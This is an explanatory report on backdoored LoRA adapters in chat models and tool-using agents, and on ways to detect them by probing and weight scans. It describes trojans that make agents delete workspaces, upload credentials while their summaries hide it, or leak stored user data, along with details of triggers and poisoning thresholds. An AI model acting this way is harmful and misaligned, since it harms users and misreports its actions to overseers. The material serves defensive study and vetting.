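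Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers and approves an adapter with a hidden trigger after a normal safety test. Anyone who knows the trigger can post it online, and the teenagers can then get answers the company promised parents it would block. The person who posted it could have found the same material elsewhere, but many of the teenagers would not have gone looking for an uncensored model. The company also pays for the answers and is responsible for them.

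A hidden switch could be more harmful if its trigger is a common phrase or topic, because people can then set it off without knowing it exists. A teenager in distress might use the phrase by chance while asking about self-harm and get an answer that the base model would have refused to give.

A hidden switch matters most when the model's own refusals are the only safeguard and strangers can send it messages. It matters less if a separate filter that does not use the adapter checks every answer, and hardly at all if the adapter only sorts messages into categories and its output never reaches a reader as text.

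Even where refusals don't matter, an adapter with a hidden switch is more suspect than one openly released as uncensored. Whoever hid the switch has deceived users about what the adapter does, and may have put other trojans in the same file.

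## Adapters that make tool-using agents act harmfully

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and a program carries out the actions that the model proposes. If an agent's adapter contains a trojan, the trigger can directly cause the agent to delete a folder or leak a password. By contrast, a trojan in a chat model produces harmful text, and the damage depends on what a reader does with it.

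### From an instruction to an action

Developers call the program around the model a harness. Suppose a user asks an agent how many files a folder contains. The harness and the model then go through four steps:

1. The harness puts the request into a template that describes the available tools and how to call them.
2. The model generates text that includes a proposed tool call, such as a command to list the folder.
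3. The harness extracts the call from the text and executes it.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2, until the model gives a final answer.

Early harnesses searched the model's ordinary text for a call in an agreed format. Newer ones expect a structured tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments in a fixed form. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out in *Kerkoporta* (2026) that the harness often executes these calls with the user's privileges.

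The adapter takes effect in step 2, whenever the model generates text. It cannot add a tool, grant a permission or execute anything itself. Matsuoka (2026) therefore argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the model and harness should be assessed together. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain.

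*Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes an agent design in which the base model runs the loop alone and calls adapters as tools when it needs a specialist answer. A trojaned adapter in this design cannot propose a command directly, but it could still mislead the agent because its answer goes into the prompt the base model uses to choose its next action. A reviewer should find out whether the adapter will choose actions itself or only supply answers.

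### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong sentence

A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but a harness may execute a bad command before anyone sees it, and some commands cannot be undone. The text may also look harmless on its own, since actions such as clicking a button or buying a product are harmful only in certain contexts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) note in *BadAgent* that an agent's output often reads as unremarkable until it controls a tool.

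Asking the user to approve each call helps only while the user checks each one. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user may check every call at first but, after a run of correct results, tends to switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

Their experiment shows how misleading that summary can be. They used LoRA to train a trojan into Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent did the requested work and also uploaded the user's credentials. It made the upload on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, nearly always alongside the call the user wanted. With the most predictable generation setting, it never mentioned the upload in its replies. The base model, given the same upload and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies.

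Pallakonda and colleagues inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged. The model therefore learned from replies that never mentioned the upload, although the training did not explicitly reward leaving it out. Because an agent's account of its work is poor evidence of what it did, a tester should read the log of tool calls instead.

### The shell and email experiments

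In an early demonstration of a trojaned adapter in an agent, Dong and colleagues used the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA with LangChain, a popular agent framework. They chose that size because smaller LLaMA models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for using tools.

In the shell experiment, the trigger was a request to install a well-known code editor. The trojaned adapter made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address instead. The script used in the test was harmless. Because real users would phrase the install request in different ways, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 100 paraphrases of it. They also collected 100 unrelated commands.

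The table shows how often the paraphrases worked. The plain method trains the trojan in directly, while FUSION merges in an over-poisoned adapter.

| Method | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Output contained the attacker's download command | Output would execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 77% | 52% |
| Plain | 30 | 70% | 64% |
| Plain | 50 | 34% | 30% |
| FUSION | 30 | 50% | 28% |
| FUSION | 50 | 55% | 23% |
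| FUSION | 100 | 99% | 86% |

The 86% is the highest of six results and is not typical. In several rows, the model often produced the attacker's command in a form that would not execute, so counting keywords alone would overstate the danger. None of the six adapters produced the download command in response to any of the 100 unrelated commands, though a test this small can miss rare false triggers.

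In the email experiment, the trigger was a request to send a specific message to a specific address, and the trojan replaced the message with one containing a phishing link. The plain method produced the attacker's keywords in 45% of trials with the smallest share of poisoned data and 63% with the next smallest. It failed with the largest share, and FUSION failed at every setting. These figures are based on keywords, so the share of trials in which the agent would have sent a phishing email may be lower.

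Dong and colleagues suspect that the email template caused the problem because it is longer than the shell template. The extra text might make training unstable and draw the model's attention away from the link between trigger and target. They did not test this by varying the length alone. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the plain method also got worse with more poisoned data in the shell experiment, which used the shorter template. Later studies have put working trojans into agents that handle long coding tasks, so a reviewer should not treat a long prompt as evidence that an adapter is safe.

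### BadAgent

Wang and colleagues tested more models and tasks in 2024. They trained trojans into three models with 6 to 13 billion weights, using two LoRA variants, AdaLoRA and QLoRA. AdaLoRA gives more rank to the more important matrices, and QLoRA saves memory by storing the base model at lower precision. The adapters changed only the attention projections.

One agent ran commands on a computer, and a phrase in the user's request made it download and run a malicious file. Another navigated websites and clicked an invisible button when a page contained one. A third shopped online and bought the attacker's product whenever it appeared on the site. In the two web tasks, the attacker needed access only to a page the agent would visit, not to the agent or its user.

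Across all 18 combinations of model, method and task, the attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, and no agent performed the attacker's action without the trigger. But Wang and colleagues kept only a tenth of the data for testing, and the shopping dataset has only about 350 examples, so occasional activations without the trigger could have gone unnoticed.

According to the paper, 50% of the training data in the main experiments was poisoned. However, a later comparison of different percentages lists the same results for one of the models, ChatGLM3, under 100%, so the true figure is uncertain. With 20% of the data poisoned, the success rate on the command-line task depended heavily on the training method. It was 35% with AdaLoRA and 100% with QLoRA.

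Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the trojans by training the agents further on clean data, but the attack success rate stayed at 90% or above. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded agent on its own records therefore can't rely on that training to remove a trojan.

### Leaking stored user data

Many agents keep a memory of the user, such as a name, a location and notes from earlier conversations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) introduces an attack called Back-Reveal that steals this memory. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from one subject, such as live streaming or dementia care, so the attacker can target a group of users who will type it without prompting. The agent then looks up the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a routine search.

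Each of these calls is normal for such an agent, and the user still gets a helpful answer. In tests on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the trojan activated on more than 94% of questions that contained the trigger. Scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

With triggers of two or more words, the false trigger rate was at most 0.3%. That test used general questions, few of which would resemble the trigger. Ordinary questions about live streaming or dementia care would be a harder test, and a reviewer who knows an adapter's intended audience can run one.

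The server can also reply with text that steers the conversation towards user details it hasn't yet collected. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns could expose about eight of ten items in a user's profile. They calculated this from single-step success rates and call it an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering the agent's questions.

In Back-Reveal, Zhang and Pei fully fine-tuned each model instead of training an adapter. The study therefore shows what a trojaned agent can do with access to memory and the internet, but not that a small adapter can learn the whole sequence. The credential upload in SilentCall makes it plausible that one could, though that upload was a single fixed command and didn't require the agent to look anything up first.

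### Where a trigger can enter

A chat model's trigger is usually in the user's message, but an agent also reads web pages, files and search results, any of which can contain one. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks triggered by the user's request from those triggered by an observation, meaning anything a tool returns. Later experiments put triggers in other places as well.

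| Where the trigger enters | Tested or proposed example | Who can put it there |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Subject words (Zhang and Pei) | The user, usually without knowing, or an attacker who can message the agent |
| Tool output | A button on a web page (Wang and colleagues) or a file name (Syros and colleagues) | Anyone who can write something the agent will read |
| The agent's own earlier text | Words the agent repeats from a search result (Zhang and Pei) | Whoever wrote the search result |
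| Surrounding conditions | The date (Pallakonda and colleagues) or an available tool (Syros and colleagues) | Nobody has to, because the condition can arise by itself |

Papers treat an agent's intermediate reasoning either as the trigger for an attack or as the place where the harm appears. Syros and colleagues summarise Yang and colleagues' work as including attacks triggered by reasoning, but the original paper's "Thought-Attack" category describes where the harm appears. For example, an agent might always use the attacker's preferred translation service and still return a correct translation. A tester who checks only final answers would miss this, wherever the trigger was.

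An agent's reasoning can also carry a trigger. In Zhang and Pei's design, the attacker's server puts trigger words in its search results, and the agent repeats them in its own text. The repeated words can reactivate the trojan on the next turn, even if the user has changed the wording. Their estimate for longer conversations relies on the trigger words staying present in this way.

Triggers in tool output differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page and relies on a clean model to obey them. A trojaned agent has already been trained to act harmfully, so the page needs to contain only the trigger. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss a trigger such as an odd file name.

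Testers cannot try every possible trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained trojans into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Triggers such as place names, a range of network addresses, a change of language and a formal writing style set off actions such as changing a bank password or deleting a file. The attacks succeeded about 100% of the time, with no false triggers.

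### What changes with the agents of 2026

Agents now work on longer tasks, read more outside material and often run with little supervision, so a trigger can reach them in more ways and a harmful action can do more damage. Structured tool calls also remove many of the formatting problems that limited the shell experiment. But current models have had much more training in reasoning and tool use, which could make a trojan harder to add.

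Syros and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by using LoRA to train trojans into Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights. They ran the models in three current coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The trigger was in the names or contents of files in five open-source projects not used in training. The agents came across it during ordinary work, such as summarising a project. Depending on the trojan, they then deleted the workspace, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control.

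The strongest versions after LoRA training succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials in which the agent encountered the trigger. Further training with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, meant to restore lost skill, raised the best success rate to 96.2%. The false trigger rate was zero for all but one of the trojans in the main comparison.

An adaptation of BadAgent's training method worked in only 1% of trials on the smaller model and none on the larger one, so the 2024 results do not carry over directly to current reasoning models. The successful trojans depended on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning, so a reviewer can check the reasoning for mentions of it. But Syros and colleagues cite work on poisoned models whose visible reasoning looked harmless, so harmless-looking reasoning does not show that an adapter is safe.

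The study also shows that high success rates may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. With less poisoned data, the trojans worked in 86% to 100% of trials on tasks like those in training, but in only 33% to 63% of trials on the unfamiliar projects. SilentCall's 99.6% success rate was measured on test conversations made in the same way as its training data, so its trojan might be less reliable in real use.

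The trojan's success rate also depended on the harness. With the larger model, a trojan trained for Claude Code worked in 91% of trials in Claude Code, 77% in Pi and 63% in Codex. With the smaller model, the rate fell from 97% in Claude Code to 37% in Codex. Syros and colleagues then made a version that required both the trigger and a particular Claude Code tool. On the larger model, it succeeded 95% of the time, but never when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. This supports Matsuoka's argument that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in an agent. A reviewer should test the adapter in the harness where it will run, with the full list of tools.

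Coding scores were an unreliable sign of the trojan. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after the trojan training. Syros and colleagues report that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of such losses, but this model's overall score was still 47.3% afterward, and the claim holds for it only if one excludes tasks that ran out of time. The smaller model ended with a higher score than its clean version on a test of command-line work, at 35.6% compared with 31.0%.

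Syros and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a complete model. LoRA was enough to add the trojan, so an attacker could presumably share just the adapter instead. Without the later reinforcement learning, though, a model using the adapter would lose some coding skill.

None of these studies tested an agent built on one of the largest open-weight models, and the evidence on whether larger models are easier to trojan is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that larger LLaMA models were easier to trojan, while Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference between their two models. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which someone activated a dormant implant and caused destruction across many agents. A much smaller attack, such as one adapter stealing one user's files, could happen without anyone reporting it.

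## Testing an adapter's behaviour before use

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to run the adapter and read its output. This works on any base model and needs no training data, but most trojans do nothing unless a test input happens to contain the trigger.

### Comparing answers with and without the adapter

The reviewer first fixes the test setup to match the planned use, so that only the adapter varies. The setup includes the exact version of the base model, the adapter's strength, the system prompt and, for an agent, the harness and its tools. Making the model always pick its most likely next word removes most of the randomness, so a difference between answers with and without the adapter comes from the adapter. But this may hide a trojan that shows up in only some randomly generated answers, so the reviewer also runs the most sensitive prompts several more times with the settings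 that users will have.

The reviewer runs each prompt through the base model twice, once with the adapter and once without, and saves both answers. Task tests come first because they show whether the adapter works at all and provide examples of ordinary answers. The reviewer then runs the probe set, which consists of inputs that might contain a trigger or bring out a particular harm.

Most pairs of answers will differ, since an adapter is meant to change the answers, so the reviewer has to judge whether each difference fits the advertised skill. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Two automatic methods compared it with its base model, and both reported only real side effects of fine-tuning: its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes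 garbled. In another experiment, a method detected harmful advice, but the description applied to only 3.4% of cases, so a reviewer who asks for the main differences between two models could easily miss it.

A reviewer who has a clean adapter for the same job can set aside the side effects more easily, because that adapter probably shares many of them.

There are three kinds of judge, and it makes sense to use all of them:

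- **A simple program** can list every link, product name, command and refusal that appears only with the adapter loaded. It is cheap enough to run on every answer, but it can't recognise bad advice or a hostile tone.
- **A language model** can judge tone and content. It works best with a specific question, such as whether an answer favours one company.
- **A person** should read whatever the other two flag, plus a random sample. The sample alone is unlikely to be enough, since the volunteers who judged ordinary answers for Dong and colleagues could hardly tell trojaned models from clean ones.

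### Choosing the probes

Testers can choose topics by considering what the adapter's users will type, starting with the ordinary vocabulary of the adapter's field. They can also consider what an attacker would gain. With a medical adapter, an attacker might want to increase sales of a drug, which suggests asking about many different illnesses. If strangers will write some of the text the model reads, the test set also needs odd phrases, codes and claims of authority.

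Tests should also vary the language and style of a question and the context around it. Some of the triggers that Huang and colleagues used in agents were in the system prompt, while the user's request stayed the same. Tests that varied only the wording of the request would have missed them.

The reviewer also has to divide a limited number of runs between trying new candidate triggers and repeating tests of each one. Suppose a trojan works on only 30% of triggered inputs. If the reviewer adds the trigger to ten different task inputs, the chance that none of them activates the trojan is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. After about ten runs on one candidate, it is usually more useful to test a new one.

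### How much poisoned data a trojan needs

Lelle ran the most detailed tests of this kind on LoRA adapters. The adapter, built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sorted prompts into harmless ones and "injection" attacks, which try to take control of an AI application. The trojan made it label an attack as harmless if the text began by citing a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

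Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546 examples and repeated the training with three random seeds. The seed determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and which attacks went into the poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples added | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 19 | 56% | 6 points |
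| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

In single runs, ten or fewer poisoned examples had no effect, and 25 gave the trojan a 100% success rate. Lelle puts the threshold for a reliable trojan at 23 examples, or 4.2% of the clean set. (The paper's introduction gives the same percentage for 25 examples, but 25 would be 4.6%.) Average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so the task test was no help in distinguishing a strong trojan from a failed one.

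Results vary widely at around 20 to 22 examples, so the same recipe can produce a strong or weak trojan, partly by chance. A clean result for one adapter is therefore weak evidence that the next one from the same publisher is clean.

The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on a larger base model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 15 examples gave an average success rate of 96%. Five examples gave an average of 26%, with individual runs between 3% and 58%.

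### Which inputs set it off

Lelle then put 42 different prefixes in front of the attack prompts to see what the adapter had learned to recognise. These are the results for an adapter with 50 poisoned examples:

| Prefix | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| ISO, NIST and similar citations with a section number | 17% |
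| Legal citations | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had learned to react to the token "RFC" (a token is a word or piece of a word as the model reads it), not to technical citations in general. An attacker can therefore trigger it by citing any RFC, while a tester who tries only an ISO citation, assuming it represents every kind of standard, would miss the trigger.

A tester who probes with broad categories could detect the trojan, although Lelle says they would miss it entirely. At a rate of 17%, about ten of the 60 attacks in the test set got through, compared with none for the clean adapter. A weaker trojan was much harder to detect this way. With 20 poisoned examples, the rate for ISO and similar citations was 4%.

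Other studies also find that a trojan responds to more than its exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative trigger words produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. Inputs that only resemble a possible trigger are therefore worth testing, although nobody can say in advance which ones will be close enough.

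### Outlier gap and mean attack rate

Lelle turned these tests into a detector. For each prefix p, let r_p be the share of attack prompts that the adapter labels as harmless when p comes first. Two numbers then summarise the whole probe set:

outlier gap = (largest r_p) − (average r_p)

mean attack rate = average r_p

Suppose a probe set has 20 prefixes. If one has a rate of 50% and the rest have 0%, the mean is 2.5% and the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 47.5 points. If all 20 have a rate of 90%, the mean is 90% and the gap is zero. A tester can therefore use the gap to detect a trojan with a narrow trigger and the mean to detect one that responds to many inputs.

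The main test used four clean adapters and 30 trojaned ones with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set each threshold at the highest value any clean adapter reached.

| Probe set | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 prefixes, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20 prefixes, without the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15 prefixes, without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

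Removing the exact trigger made no difference because five other RFC citations remained. With all six removed, the detector missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose trojans were unreliable anyway.

The method could not have raised any false alarms in this test, because its thresholds came from the same four clean adapters. The threshold for the gap is low, at 0.025. With 60 attack prompts, one mistake on a single prefix gives a rate of about 0.017 and two give 0.033, so two chance mistakes on the same prefix are enough to flag a clean adapter. This seems to have happened in a later experiment, where a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031. A reviewer using the method should test several clean adapters for the same task and use the results to set a new threshold.

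Lelle describes the detector as needing no knowledge of the attacker's goal. That is true only because a filter for attacks has one obvious failure, letting an attack through. A reviewer testing a chatbot would first have to decide which outputs to count, and would probably need separate counts for links, refusals and each other harm.

### Other base models and a different trigger

With the thresholds unchanged, the detector correctly classified all seven adapters tested on Qwen 2.5 7B, including a clean one, and all four on Llama 3.2 1B. Lelle considers this the study's strongest result, particularly because a separate statistic computed from the weights failed on the 7B model.

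The Llama adapters, however, learned from the same training data to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger phrase. In the two with strong trojans, prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" worked about 90% of the time or more, and prefixes that didn't begin with those letters worked 6% to 10% of the time. Even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked, because Llama's first token for that word is "per". The probe set without RFC citations did well on Llama by luck, because nine of its prefixes started with that token.

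A second trigger was harder to find. It was a longer phrase, mostly of common words, that claimed an administrator's authorisation. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 79%. The trojan responded to close variants of the phrase but hardly to anything else. When Lelle removed the phrase and its variants from the probe set, the three trojaned adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one had 0.029, so the gap no longer distinguished them. The mean attack rate did slightly better, with two of the three trojaned adapters above its threshold.

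This result is more relevant than the perfect scores when vetting a stranger's adapter, because those scores came from probe sets that overlapped the trigger, and a reviewer can't know whether their own probe set does.

### Where in the model the trojan acts

To find the part of the model that the trojan depends on, Lelle also ran a trojaned adapter on 30 triggered attacks and replaced the output of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with a clean adapter's output. If the trojan depends on those matrices, the replacement should stop it.

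Without any replacement, the trojan worked in 22 of the 30 attacks. Replacing the last matrix of the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) in layers 18 to 21 reduced that number to 1. Replacing another feed-forward matrix, the gate, in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 3. Replacing the value matrix in the attention part never reduced it below 14.

This agrees with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that removing the feed-forward part disables many trojans. The drop from 22 to 14 suggests that the value matrix plays some part, although Lelle calls it uninvolved. The experiment compared only one trojaned adapter with one clean one, and did not test the other three attention matrices.

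### The 600-prompt scan

Dong and colleagues tried a probe set on chat models, where the possible triggers are far more varied. They assumed the defender knows that a request for information might set off the trojan, but doesn't know how the request is worded. Four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Yi 34B) each wrote 150 such requests. The table shows how many of the 600 made each trojaned adapter produce the attacker's web address.

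| Attack | 7B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 1 (0.17%) | 0 |
| POLISHED | 4 (0.67%) | 6 (1.00%) |
| FUSION, merged with Vicuna | 4 (0.67%) | 22 (3.67%) |

Only the result with 22 hits clearly stands out. The highest false trigger rates for these attacks on ordinary questions were between 0.19% and 0.97%, so the other five results are about what might appear without any probing. A defender who rejected adapters with rates above 2%, for example, would have accepted all five.

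A percentage is a poor test here, though, because even one made-up web address is strong evidence if somebody notices it. Dong and colleagues could count hits because they knew which address to search for. A reviewer who doesn't know the address would have to list every address in the 600 answers and check the unfamiliar ones, which is tedious but possible.

All 22 hits came from the 150 requests that Yi wrote, a rate of 15%. The 450 requests from the other three models produced no hits, so a defender without Yi would have found nothing. Many of Yi's requests asked for detailed information on a topic, with evidence, which is close to the meaning of the real trigger. Dong and colleagues suggest using successful probes to write new ones, which might eventually recover the trigger.

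### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose a fraction p of all the probes a reviewer might write would set off the trojan. One probe misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the plain 7B adapter in the scan, p was about 0.17%. A fresh set of 600 probes would miss its trojan with probability 0.9983⁶⁰⁰, or about 36%. (One hit in 600 gives only a rough estimate of p, so the true chance could be quite different.)

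| Share of probes that set off the trojan | Chance that 600 probes all miss | Probes needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | almost zero | 81 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 299 |
| 0.17% | 36% | 1,761 |
| 0.01% | 94% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but those in the scan were not. If the 3.67% rate had applied equally to every writer, the chance of 450 misses in a row would have been about one in 20 million. Hundreds of similar probes may reveal little more than a few would, so using several writers is better than asking one for a longer list.

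Some triggers are so unlikely to appear in a random probe that running more probes hardly helps. If a trigger is a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a random five-word sequence has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching it. Composite triggers have several parts that must appear together. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a trojan trained to activate only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. If each part appeared independently in 1% of probes, both would appear in 1% × 1% = 0.01%, and 600 probes would have a 94% chance of missing the trojan. The report's trigger uses random phrases, which makes the chance of a hit practically zero.

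If 600 independent probes all give clean results, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of probes of that kind set off a trojan. This doesn't cover other kinds of input, such as questions about gout, which real users may ask every day even if nobody thought to include them in the probe set.

A clean result should reassure a reviewer less if the probes were likely to miss the kind of trojan they suspect. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an adapter contains a trojan. A clean result lowers that to about 4% if the probes had a 36% chance of missing the trojan, but only to about 9.5% if they had a 94% chance of missing it.

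### Looking for a trigger without guessing it

Guessing works badly for rare triggers, so some researchers try to get the trigger from the model itself. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) relies on the tendency of trojaned models to memorise their poisoned training examples. With suitable prompting, a model will often repeat whole examples, including the trigger. Microsoft built a scanner that collects this text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some trained with LoRA, and reports few false alarms.

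The scanner works best if the trojan always gives the same reply. Matsuoka reports that for trojans that write insecure code in varying ways, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, and that it may miss triggers that depend on context. A reviewer can use the phrases it finds as extra probes, but an empty list doesn't show that the adapter is safe.

Another approach looks for prompts that the model processes unusually, even if its answer is normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the trojan, because those prompts almost never contain the trigger. The paper then runs 518 groups of ten prompts through both models and ranks the groups by how much the models' internal activity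 still differs.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a trojan that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a trojan with a fixed code word, the method scored 0.40 and a random order 0.17. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include some. Near misses also didn't always stand out from ordinary prompts, scoring less than one standard deviation higher for two of the four trojans that the team trained itself.

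A reviewer can also exaggerate the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next token, then extends the difference until a rare failure becomes common enough to count. The method estimates failures that fine-tuning has made rarer, so it moves away from the fine-tuned model. A reviewer looking for a trojan would move in the opposite direction, to strengthen whatever the adapter adds. That might reveal a trojan that a probe activates only faintly, but not one that the probe doesn't activate at all.

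Running 1,761 probes with and without the adapter means generating 3,522 answers for each adapter tested. That much computing is reasonable for a company that wants to approve one file, but less so for a hub. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) consider test inputs impractical for screening thousands of adapters with unknown triggers, and examine the weight files instead.

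## Scanning an adapter's weights without running it

A hub can scan an adapter's weight file without running any prompts or guessing the trigger. The weights that produce a trojan's behaviour are in the file whether or not anyone types the trigger, so a scan might find traces of them. One method from Lelle takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so a single machine could scan 36,000 adapters in about ten hours.

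A scan also lets a hub check a stranger's adapter before running it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that open models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which might let a trojan stay hidden during behavioural testing.

### Singular values and the statistics built on them

An adapter's correction to a weight matrix is itself a matrix. Most weight scans describe it by its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It triples the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a mixture of these two, so none grows by more than a factor of three.

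A rank-8 correction has at most eight singular values above zero, however large the matrix is. Software can get them from an 8 by 8 matrix, which keeps the calculation fast. If the values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, four statistics summarise them:

- The largest value, σ₁, is the correction's strongest effect in any direction.
- The norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), measures the correction's overall size.
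- The concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), is the largest value's share of the total.
- The entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where each p is one value's share of the total, is highest when all the values are equal.

| Singular values | Largest | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2.24 and 2.24 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 2 | 6 | 6.32 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

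The first two matrices have the same norm, but the second acts equally in both directions. The third is twice the first, so its largest value and norm are doubled, but the other two statistics are unchanged. Longer training can also make a correction larger, so a high norm may have nothing to do with a trojan.

The usual reason to expect a trace in the weights is that a trojan is a simple rule. If one trigger always leads to one response, the adapter may store the rule in a single strong direction. That would raise the largest singular value and the concentration, and lower the entropy.

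### Largest singular values alone

Dong and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea. For each adapter, they computed the largest singular value of the correction to Q and of the correction to V, and plotted the pair as a point, repeating this for shallow, middle and deep layers. Their trojaned adapters formed a tight cluster, while clean adapters from Hugging Face were widely spread.

The cluster came from the training settings, not from the trojan, though it looks like successful detection. Dong and colleagues had also trained clean adapters with the same settings as the trojaned ones, and these landed next to the cluster. If the researchers had compared the trojaned adapters only with downloaded ones, they would have built a detector for their own training recipe. Anyone who trains a detector on trojaned adapters from a laboratory and clean ones from a hub could make this mistake.

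### PEFTGuard

A neural network can also learn to distinguish clean adapters from trojaned ones by their weights, without anyone choosing statistics in advance. Sun, Cong and colleagues did this in *PEFTGuard* (2024; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025). For this, they built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters for a range of base models, tasks and attacks. The clean and trojaned adapters for each task come from the same source data, so the classifier cannot succeed just by recognising where an adapter came from.

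PEFTGuard multiplies B and A for each target module and stacks the products into one block. For a Llama 2 7B adapter that changes Q and V in 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. The classifier's first layer condenses the block, and the remaining layers classify the adapter as clean or trojaned. The products have the same shape at every rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks. A classifier trained at rank 256 classified at least 96% of adapters correctly at each of eight other ranks, from 8 to 2,048.

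On Llama 2 7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of task and attack. Guessing would score about 50%. For adapters that follow general instructions, PEFTGuard scored 100%, compared with 51% for an older method that queries the model.

The classifier did much worse on attacks it had not seen in training. Sun and colleagues trojaned news classifiers with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They trained the trojan-detecting classifier on one kind and tested it on each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. In the other, a classifier trained on sentence-structure trojans recognised writing-style trojans 95% of the time. Training on three kinds at once, with a method designed to help the classifier generalise, raised accuracy on the fourth to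 between 90% and 95%. A hub should therefore include as many kinds of attack as possible in its training set.

Changing the adapters' training method can even reverse the classifier's ranking. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA ones, it gave every trojaned adapter a lower suspicion score than every clean one.

Base models with different matrix sizes also need separate classifiers. In one test, about 100 labelled adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, but someone has to train those adapters, including the trojaned ones.

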